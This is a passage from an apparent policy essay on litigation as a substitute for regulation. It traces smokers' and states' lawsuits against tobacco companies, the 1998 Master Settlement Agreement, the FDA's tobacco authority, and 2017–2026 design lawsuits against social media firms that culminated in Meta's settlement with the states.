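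Both of Shavell's predictions seem to hold here. Small drillers had been taking too little care and drilling too much. Some of the improvement may have come from careless companies cutting back or leaving rather than becoming more careful, which the theory also predicts.

The Texas requirement only partly solved the problem. The state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission, collects bonds from oil companies before they start work, and the amount depends on how many wells a company has. In 2020, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in the state, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, and many abandoned wells followed. An advocacy group told the magazine that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them.

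Compulsory car insurance may have reduced safety, if Cohen and Dehejia are right that newly insured drivers became less careful. The contrast with oil wells fits Shavell's distinction between what insurers can and can't observe. An insurer can look up whether a drilling company has a history of spills. In the years that Cohen and Dehejia studied, a car insurer knew about a customer's past crashes and tickets but could rarely watch the customer drive.

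Insurers regularly see bad drivers and leaking wells, so neither study shows what would happen if the law required insurance against a catastrophe that has never occurred. A firm might also be careless for reasons that have little to do with its assets. Trout, who asks whether large AI developers are judgment-proof, adds that firms may expect a government rescue, cut corners in a race for market share, or have founders who are too optimistic to take the danger seriously.

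## Tobacco, 1954 to today: lawsuits that did the work of regulation

Cigarettes killed about 438,000 Americans in 2005, far more than any other product. Many people had lung cancer, and the big cigarette makers were rich enough to pay large awards, but for forty years no smoker collected any damages from the companies. In the 1990s, state governments sued. Congress failed to pass a law that would have raised the price of cigarettes and restricted advertising, but soon afterward the states' settlement with the companies did both.

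### Why smokers lost

The first lawsuit by a smoker came in 1954, shortly after laboratory studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer. Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, counts more than 200 claims by the early 1990s, none successful.

Proving causation was one obstacle for smokers who sued, as it had been for Clarence Borel. For decades the companies argued that a statistical link between smoking and cancer did not prove that one caused the other. A jury that rejected this argument still had to decide whether smoking had caused the particular smoker's cancer. The smoker might have a kind of lung cancer that smoking seldom causes, or might have worked with asbestos. To answer such points, a smoker's lawyer could need a pathologist, an oncologist, an epidemiologist and an expert on addiction.

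The companies also blamed the smoker. Daynard and Gottlieb's *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* describes this as a cornerstone of the industry's defense, even when the smoker had died. Under a doctrine called assumption of risk, people who knowingly accept a danger can't recover damages when it hurts them. Borel had not known that asbestos dust stayed in his lungs, but smokers had a health warning on every pack from 1966. Strict liability, which had saved Borel's case, didn't help smokers much either. In 1965 the American Law Institute said that ordinary tobacco was not a defective product just because smoking it might be harmful.

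Few lawyers could afford to test these defenses. Rabin's *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (1992) describes the tobacco companies' strategy of making each lawsuit as expensive as possible and never offering to settle. Paying one smoker would have encouraged thousands of others to sue, so it made sense for a company to spend far more on a case than the case was worth.

Rose Cipollone's family came closest to winning. She had smoked since 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, although it found her 80% responsible for her own illness. An appeals court overturned the award, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court. A 1969 federal law had strengthened the warning label and barred states from imposing their own health requirements on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Court held that an award of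 damages could amount to such a requirement. Smokers therefore could not claim that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, though they could still sue over fraud, conspiracy or broken promises. The family dropped the case later that year rather than face a second trial.

The labels thus protected the companies twice, since they preempted some claims and gave the companies evidence that smokers had known the risk.

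### Plaintiffs who had never smoked

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies for what the state had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. When a smoker sued, a company could argue that the smoker had chosen to smoke, but it could hardly use that defense against a state. Because Mississippi sued over its total medical bills, it also hoped to avoid proving what had caused each patient's disease.

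The legal theory was shaky. Mississippi argued that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by leaving taxpayers to pay for the harm. But as Rabin points out, that is true only if the companies should have paid for the harm, which again depends on whether smokers were responsible for their own illnesses. An Iowa court dismissed that state's case.

Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, add that the states ignored what they saved when smokers died early. By Viscusi's estimate for 1995, each pack sold in the United States led to 58 cents of extra medical costs but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing home care. With some smaller items included, the net saving to other people was 32 cents a pack. Mississippi's lawyers called this argument "ghoulish" and asked the court to exclude it before the companies had raised it. The estimate leaves out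 the value of the years smokers lost, so it bears only on what taxpayers were owed.

The companies' own documents made these weak claims a threat to the industry. In 1994 a paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, one of the largest cigarette makers. In one of the documents, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Within weeks of the leak, the heads of the big tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Minnesota sued in August 1994, accusing the companies of consumer fraud and of conspiring to suppress research and keep safer cigarettes off the market. It then used discovery to obtain tens of millions of pages.

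Private lawyers also tried to combine smokers' claims. One class action, *Castano*, could have covered 40 million people. The Fifth Circuit rejected it in 1996, partly because courts would eventually have to examine each smoker's knowledge and behavior separately. The states' suits avoided that problem, and by the summer of 1997 forty states had sued.

In June 1997 the companies and the states agreed on a plan that needed an act of Congress. The companies would pay $368 billion over 25 years, accept federal regulation and face penalties if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule. In return, they wanted protection from class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct and a $5 billion annual limit on what they paid to individual smokers. Congress raised the price to $516 billion and removed the protections. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed.

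By then the companies had settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, whose cases were the most advanced, for a total of $36.8 billion. Minnesota settled during its trial, before a verdict, so no jury ever decided whether a state's claim was valid.

### A settlement that works like a tax

After the bill failed, the companies negotiated directly with the other 46 states, which signed the Master Settlement Agreement on November 23, 1998. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. South Carolina alone received more than $63 million in April 2026, according to its Attorney General's announcement (2026). People often compare Meta's 2026 settlement over social media with the tobacco agreement.

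The settlement payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell now, whereas in an ordinary settlement a company pays for harm it has already done. The total was set at $8 billion a year for 2004 to 2007 and $9 billion from 2018, adjusted for inflation and changes in sales. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that this equaled a tax of 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents with the four separate settlements included. Under this formula, a company that had deceived smokers for decades would owe nothing once it stopped selling cigarettes, and a new company would pay the full charge even if its cigarettes were completely safe.

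This arrangement suited both sides. The big companies all faced a similar charge, so they could pass most of it on to smokers, whereas a single large payment would have come from their shareholders. The states could collect more in total, because a lump sum could not have exceeded what the companies were worth at the time.

The states' shares of the money did not closely match their shares of smoking-related medical costs. New York and California each got about 13%, although New York had about 15% of the costs and California less than 9%. Alabama, which never sued, got a share of the money slightly larger than its share of the costs.

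The agreement also sets extensive rules for the companies' conduct. Hering's *Tobacco* (2018), a chapter for the National Association of Attorneys General, lists bans on billboards, advertisements on public transit, cartoons in cigarette advertising, branded merchandise and paid placement in films. Each company may sponsor only one event or series a year under a cigarette brand name. The companies had to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and they may not lobby against certain measures to reduce youth smoking. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)*, the agreement placed few limits on newspaper and magazine advertising and still allowed human figures such as the Marlboro cowboy.

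Some of these terms went further than a legislature probably could have, because a company can give up free-speech rights in a settlement. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down several Massachusetts limits on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly because they violated the companies' freedom of speech.

The states had to keep enforcing the terms. California sued R.J. Reynolds over advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers, and an appeals court found that the company knew it was reaching teenagers as much as young adults. Three states stopped a hip-hop campaign for Kool cigarettes. Vermont won an $8.3 million penalty over claims that Eclipse cigarettes might carry less risk of cancer.

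The limits reduced advertising. The companies' spending on marketing other than discounts and free packs fell from about $1.9 billion in 1998 to about $750 million in 2005. Critics often cite the rise in total marketing spending over the same period, from $8 billion to $13 billion, as proof that the limits failed, but more than nine-tenths of the 2005 total went to discounts and free packs. Those discounts will, however, have offset part of the price increase.

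### An archive for other people's lawsuits

The companies also had to keep the documents they had produced in lawsuits on public websites until 2010. The University of California, San Francisco now archives them permanently. Public access to the documents made later cases much cheaper to prepare. Patricia Henley's lawyer assembled 790 industry documents for her suit against Philip Morris. The judge admitted only ten, but the jury still awarded her $50 million in punitive damages, more than twice what she had asked for. Courts later cut the award to $9 million.

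Large jury awards against tobacco companies often did not survive appeal. A Los Angeles jury awarded Betty Bullock $28 billion in punitive damages in 2002, and after an appeal a second jury awarded $13.8 million. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion to a class of sick smokers in *Engle v. R.J. Reynolds*. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the award and dissolved the class in 2006, but it let individual smokers use some of the jury's findings in their own suits. This made as many as 9,000 suits possible, according to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*. The companies had hoped that settling with the states would reduce their legal risk. Viscusi and Hersch think it encouraged more lawsuits, because jurors had heard of cigarette makers paying out billions.

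### Keeping out cheaper cigarettes

The companies that signed the agreement worried that others would stay out, avoid the charge and sell cheaper cigarettes. The agreement therefore encouraged each state to pass an escrow law. This law requires a company that doesn't sign to deposit an amount per pack similar to the charge in a bank account for 25 years, in case the state later wins a lawsuit against it. Otherwise, the company gets the money back.

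States had a strong reason to pass these laws. If the signatories lose 4% of the market, as the agreement measures it, and economic consultants find that the settlement was a significant cause, their payments to the states can fall by three times as much, or 12%. States that diligently enforced their escrow laws are exempt from the reduction, so the others absorb all of it, and one of them could lose its entire payment for the year.

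The original escrow law had a large loophole that let a company recover any deposit above what the state would have received if the company had signed the national settlement. Missouri's share of the settlement was about 2%, so a company that sold all its cigarettes there could get back almost 98% of its deposit. By 2018 all but one state had closed the loophole.

The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Policy* calls the agreement collusive and perhaps the worst antitrust violation of a generation. The danger was real, since it would be illegal for companies to openly agree among themselves to advertise less. But Viscusi and Hersch, who share many of Cato's objections, found no firm evidence of serious harm to competition by 2005. Philip Morris had about 49% of the market in both 1998 and 2005, and market concentration barely changed even though R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson merged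 in between. More than 40 smaller companies also joined the agreement, and courts rejected every challenge to it that they ruled on.

### Prices, smoking and prevention

A pack cost about $2.18 on average before the settlement, so an extra 40 cents raised the price by 18.4%. Studies of cigarette demand find that a 10% price increase reduces sales by about 4% to 7%. The settlement should therefore have reduced sales by 7% to 13%. Consumption per adult fell by 7.9% between 1998 and 1999, which fits the lower end of that range.

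Sloan and Trogdon (2004), whose results Viscusi and Hersch report, estimated that the agreement, through the higher price and the marketing limits combined, reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older adults. If 20% of a group had smoked without the agreement, a 5% reduction would bring that to 19%. This is a modest effect, but 1% of American adults is more than two million people. Studies that Rabin cites found that laws against smoking at work reduce smoking by a similar proportion, 3.8% to 6%.

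Smoking was declining well before the settlement. About 42% of adults smoked in 1965, 25% in 1997 and 11% in 2023, a fall of roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement. Among high school students, the rate fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 15.7% in 2013. Daynard, quoted in the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement*, credits the higher prices. They probably helped, because teenagers are especially sensitive to price, but taxes and smoke-free laws also spread in those years. Rabin ranks public information, smoke-free laws and taxes above litigation as causes of the overall decline.

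The states could have achieved more if they had spent the money on prevention. Between 2000 and 2005, only 3.5% of the settlement payments, including money borrowed against future payments, went to tobacco control, while about 23% covered budget shortfalls. Tennessee used its whole payment to balance its budget, and Kentucky spent half of its payment on economic help for tobacco farmers. State prevention funding for fiscal 2026 was still only 3.4% of the $21.7 billion that states expected from settlements and tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The agreement required the companies to fund a national antismoking foundation but let the states spend their payments as they liked.

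The payments also gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival. By 2005 the states had raised $16 billion by selling bonds backed by future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading buyers of "light" cigarettes, and the company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. The order threatened its next payment to the states, and the value of their tobacco bonds fell by 20%. New York could sell new tobacco bonds only by promising to cover any shortfall itself. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the judgment.

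### The FDA gets authority over tobacco

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to regulate cigarettes before the settlement. In 1996 it classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and it issued rules to limit sales and advertising to minors. The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the agency this power. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were drug devices, the FDA would have to ban them as too dangerous, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on the market.

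In 1999 the Justice Department sued the tobacco companies for fraud under a racketeering law written mainly for organized crime. An appeals court barred the government from seeking $280 billion in past profits, its most threatening claim. But in 2006, after a long trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented and deceived the American public" for fifty years. She ordered them to stop using terms such as "low tar" and "light" and to publish corrections. Appeals and disputes over the wording delayed the first corrections until November 2017.

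Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act bans "light" and "mild" labels and most flavors, but not menthol. It requires companies to report their ingredients and pay fees to fund the FDA's work, which Viscusi and Hersch expected to add about 6 cents to the price of a pack. The agency can limit nicotine but can't ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine. Philip Morris supported the act, while smaller rivals feared that advertising limits would protect its market lead.

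The FDA has had trouble going beyond what Congress wrote into the act. In 2010 it issued rules on sales to minors, much like those the Court had blocked. The act also called for large picture warnings, but an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the second in January 2025. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Just before President Biden left office that month, the agency proposed cutting nicotine in cigarettes enough to make them much less addictive.

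The agency was also slow to act on e-cigarettes. It took authority over them in 2016, and by 2019 more than a quarter of high school students were using them. It later refused to authorize most flavored products, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency in a dispute over those refusals. Use among high school students had fallen to about 8% by 2024.

### The argument over regulation by litigation

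Viscusi and Hersch object that a few attorneys general and companies made tax and regulatory policy in secret. No legislature had authorized the settlement, and it took effect without the cost estimate and public comments that an agency rule would have needed. The settlement's cost falls mostly on smokers, who increasingly have low incomes and had no representative in the negotiations. Private lawyers working for Mississippi received $1.43 billion, and those working for Florida received $3.43 billion, under contracts that the states had not opened to competitive bidding.

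Defenders answer that Congress was under the industry's influence, so waiting for a proper law would have meant waiting indefinitely. They also argue that only discovery could have exposed what the companies knew.

The critics are right about the process, and the lawyers' fees are hard to defend. But state legislatures were not completely excluded, because they passed the escrow laws and decided how to spend the settlement money. How they spent it weakens the case for leaving tobacco policy to them.

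The claim about Congress is partly convincing. Congress rejected the 1997 plan and left the FDA without authority over tobacco for nine years after the Supreme Court's decision. State and local governments were much harder for the industry to control. California voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents in 1988, and by 2006 eighteen states and 342 municipalities had banned smoking in restaurants. Between 1998 and 2008 twenty states raised their cigarette taxes by at least $1 a pack, more than twice the settlement's charge. The lawsuits may have made these increases easier. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* estimates that state taxes were about 10 cents a pack higher after the settlement than they would have been without it.

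The best argument for the lawsuits is that discovery made the companies' documents public. Americans knew that smoking was dangerous long before the states sued, largely because of the Surgeon General's 1964 report and the news coverage that followed. They knew far less about how much the companies had concealed. Leaks revealed some of it, but Rabin thinks the full story might never have become public without the lawsuits. He also thinks public anger at the companies plausibly helped the campaigns for higher taxes and smoke-free laws. If so, the documents may have reduced smoking more than the 40 cents the settlement added to the price of a pack, though nobody has measured their effect.

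## Social media, 2017 to 2026: from legal immunity to a $17 billion settlement

Cigarette makers had to fight smokers' lawsuits one at a time, but for years a federal statute usually let social media companies end a lawsuit before they had to hand over any documents. Lawyers eventually got around the statute by suing over how the companies designed their apps instead of what people posted on them. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost two jury trials and then agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion.

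### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to help the young internet grow. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a lie about Dana on Facebook, Dana can sue the stranger but not Meta. A newspaper that printed the same lie in a reader's letter could be liable.

Courts read the statute broadly. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran got a flood of angry calls and sued the company for being slow to remove the posts. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997, holding that Section 230 bars lawsuits over a publisher's usual decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter something. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024)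 lists defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking among the claims that courts later dismissed. A company could still be liable for content it had helped to create.

Because judges could usually apply Section 230 before discovery, the public rarely learned what a company had known.

Early attempts to sue over design failed. In 2017 Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr because a former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was a defective product because it had no effective way to keep out an abusive user. Federal courts dismissed the claim because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted.

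### The speed filter

On May 28, 2017, a car carrying three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road and hit a tree, killing all three. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used Snapchat's speed filter, which printed the user's speed over a photo or video. Snapchat also gave out trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would earn one.

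The parents of two of the men sued Snap, which makes Snapchat, for negligent design, saying the company had ignored news stories, a petition and at least three earlier accidents. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Judge Kim Wardlaw (2021) reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product has nothing to do with publishing. Snap could have met that duty without changing or removing anything its users had posted, for example by dropping the filter.

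Under the decision, the parents still could not blame Snap for showing their sons other people's speeding videos, because that would have made Snap liable as a publisher. The court let the parents try to prove that the filter had caused the crash, but did not decide whether it had. Snap removed the filter the following month.

### What Meta's researchers had found

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research from Facebook, now Meta. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages before she left. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, girls who had the problem were more likely to think Instagram helped than hurt.

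The survey showed that Meta's own researchers had raised a possible danger, although a survey like that can't show that Instagram caused anyone's illness. It also led to an investigation by a bipartisan group of states, as Ortutay (2026) recounts in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

Arturo Béjar, who used to lead child safety work at Meta, supplied another survey, in which about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. Béjar had sent his concerns to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and later described them to the Senate and a jury.

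According to court filings that became public in November 2025, discovery also turned up a 2020 Meta study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project. It said the method was flawed because people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Meta didn't run a better study.

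### Thousands of suits in two courts

After *Lemmon*, families, school districts and states sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube. Judges gathered more than 3,000 of the cases in a state court in Los Angeles and more than 3,000 others in a federal court in Oakland, California, under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the private plaintiffs' complaints feature by feature, and allowed claims over only some of the features that supposedly kept teenagers online. She let the plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a user's appearance. She held that Section 230 protected the companies from claims over endless feeds, the lack of a default time limit and the lack of a block on late-night use. Meta still agreed later to time limits and a night block.

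### Two verdicts in two days

New Mexico had sued Meta on its own. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that the company had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden evidence that adults were sexually exploiting children on its apps. The jury counted thousands of violations, each with its own penalty, and the penalties totaled $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

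The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M., who testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their apps, that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and that both companies had failed to warn of a danger they knew about. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

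Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, so the award itself hardly mattered, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether trial. If all 3,000 cases in Los Angeles were worth as much as hers, the total would be $18 billion. That is surely too high, because some plaintiffs would lose, but a realistic estimate would require more trials.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

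A second Los Angeles trial, with a 15-year-old boy from Florida as the plaintiff, was due to begin on July 27. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him, and he then dropped his claims against Meta without any payment from it. His lawyers cited the litigation's overall success and his worries about sitting through weeks of trial, according to *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026).

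### A judge writes safety rules for New Mexico

The New Mexico case had a second phase, without a jury. On August 6 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. He compared its apps to factories that pollute, with psychological harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The money will fund state programs, according to Moon (2026), *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*.

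He also ordered changes to the apps. Users under 18 in New Mexico could use them for at most 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta would have to hide like counts from minors unless a parent chose otherwise, display warnings, restrict its AI chatbots and stop adults from messaging children they aren't connected to. The order set no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

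Biedscheid's order left out autoplay, endless scrolling and personalized recommendations, which had been the main targets of the lawsuits. He reasoned that banning them only at Meta would put it at a disadvantage, because other companies use the same features. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed because she thinks those features contribute a great deal to problematic use. A legislature could have avoided the difficulty by writing one rule for every company, whereas a judge can only give orders to the company being sued.

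### The states' trial in Oakland

Twenty-nine states were suing Meta together in Gonzalez Rogers's court. They accused it of designing features that encourage compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. They also said it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which a 1998 federal privacy law forbids. In June she refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial.

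California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on August 18. State consumer laws set a penalty for each violation, and an app with millions of teenage users could have an enormous number of violations. Meta calculated that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, almost as much as the whole company was worth. In *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (Associated Press, 2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann said that such an award would bankrupt Meta and in effect make the states its owners, but he thought it extremely unlikely. When authors sued the AI company Anthropic over copying, the case ended at about $3,000 per book, far below the $150,000 they had claimed.

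Béjar testified in the first week, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying in the second. The jury was still expecting Zuckerberg to testify when Meta settled on August 26.

### Who settled, and for how much

Reports differ on how many states joined the deal. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which makes 51 attorneys general. They include the 29 states with cases before Gonzalez Rogers and others that had sued in their own courts, such as Tennessee, which was in the middle of its trial. Some reports give 48 states, 52 attorneys general or $18 billion because they add Texas, which made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. The other two states were New Mexico, which had already won its case, and Florida, whose attorney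 general refused to join.

Gonzalez Rogers soon approved the agreement for the 29 states in her case after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, an average of $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. Besides claims about children, Massachusetts' share settles claims that Facebook failed to protect users' data from Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

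Meta owes the other $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and payments, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meta gains if its rivals are restricted too, because a teenager who reaches the time limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to TikTok. The clause also gives the states a multibillion-dollar incentive to pursue the other companies. The tobacco settlement dealt with the risk of losing business to competitors through laws that charged companies outside the agreement.

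### What Meta has to change

The main terms apply to users aged 13 to 17:

- Facebook and Instagram together shut off after two hours a day, and from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. If the rivals accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- Meta silences notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- The apps interrupt a teenager after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total.
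- Meta hides like counts, removes filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and makes teenagers' accounts private by default.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized, and prompts offer to turn off autoplay.
- Meta has to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Most of these protections depend on identifying which users are teenagers. Meta has a year to build a system that can tell, without asking for government identification, whether a user is under 13, a teenager or an adult. The other protections take effect within four to six months, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's office, 2026).

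CyberInsider reports that most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block initially last only five. Those two are probably the most likely to reduce teenagers' time on the apps, and therefore Meta's advertising revenue.

Meta and the states will jointly choose an independent auditor to check compliance. The auditor can see internal data and documents, except those covered by attorney-client privilege, and reports to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will get summaries, but the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that only the states and the courts can enforce the deal. A parent whose child gets around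 the night block therefore can't sue over it. Individuals and school districts keep their own claims against Meta.

The settlement mostly limits how long teenagers use the apps and leaves the basic design alone, including endless scrolling. Béjar said it "addresses but does not solve very significant problems", and Meetali Jain, who runs a group that sues technology companies, objected that it relies too much on parents. Even so, it goes further than anything Congress has required of a social media company.

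### Why the later cases taught less

TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. The next bellwether trial in Los Angeles was to combine the cases of an 18-year-old from Mississippi and a 16-year-old from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled with both plaintiffs in the weeks before the trial, Meta settled in late October, and Snap settled on November 2, just before opening statements. The terms are secret.

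In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says that bellwether trials are a kind of sampling, which fails if the parties drop out of the sample. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies have decent arguments, especially on causation, but don't trust a jury to follow them. So they settle even cases they might win. The tobacco companies had the opposite strategy of never paying a smoker. The social media companies may be settling because the first jury to decide one of these personal injury cases sided with the plaintiff.

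Settling also keeps documents out of open court. Sarah Gardner, a longtime critic of Snap, believes the company settled in November for that reason. She may be right, though a company that expects to lose has other reasons to settle. The states' summaries of the Meta deal mention no public archive like the one that came out of the tobacco cases.

### Is a design claim really about speech?

Some lawyers think design claims are a trick to evade Section 230. *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the filter's only purpose was to help users create content. Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong* adds that Snapchat warned users not to take pictures while driving.

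The objection applies even more to feeds, because an endless feed of dull content wouldn't keep anyone scrolling. If teenagers can't stop scrolling because they like the videos, a legal duty to make the feed less absorbing looks a lot like a duty to show them different videos.

Courts have usually answered, as in *Lemmon*, that a company can fix the design without changing what users post. A two-hour limit, for example, works the same way whether a teenager is watching videos about cooking or dieting. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously agreed in *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms* (2026), letting the state sue over features that it said Meta had designed to addict children. Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and may have eliminated it there. A month later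 a trial judge applied the ruling to TikTok, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts’ Addiction Claims* (2026).

In 2024 another federal appeals court found a different way around Section 230 when it let a mother sue TikTok, which had recommended videos of a choking game to her ten-year-old daughter. The girl died trying it. As the Mass Law Blog explains, Section 230 covers only information from someone else, and the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. This reasoning could also help the companies, because the First Amendment protects a company's own speech. But that defense is slower and less certain, since a court first has to decide whether the Constitution protects the speech in question.

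The objection seems strong for claims about recommendations and fairly strong for claims about endless feeds. It is weak for claims about age checks or messages from adult strangers, and it hardly applies to false statements about safety, which were a large part of the states' case. Lawyers have since brought design claims against chatbot makers, who will find it harder to argue that someone else wrote the words.

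### How good is the evidence of harm?

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Critics such as the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge reply that combining girls with boys, and social media with television, hides a larger effect on girls who use social media heavily.

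Correlations can't show whether social media harms teenagers, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Two studies with better designs found harm, but neither studied today's teenagers. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved slightly. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. A National Academies committee reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, although some features could harm some young people.

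It is even harder to say which feature causes the harm. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for any single feature will look weak because the features work in combination. That makes it hard for plaintiffs to identify the defect that a design claim requires, and for regulators to decide what to ban.

Social media can seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is small. A jury in a case like K.G.M.'s has to decide only whether the apps were a substantial factor in one person's illness. An agency writing a rule for every teenager needs to know the average effect too, because the rule also restricts the many teenagers the apps don't hurt.

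### Governments that acted in advance

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks, TikTok suspended the points two days later, and by August it had made a binding promise not to restore them. No American lawsuit over social media has worked nearly that fast. The Commission has been slower with features that were already popular. It began investigating TikTok's main app in February 2024 and took two years to reach even a preliminary finding that its endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the law.

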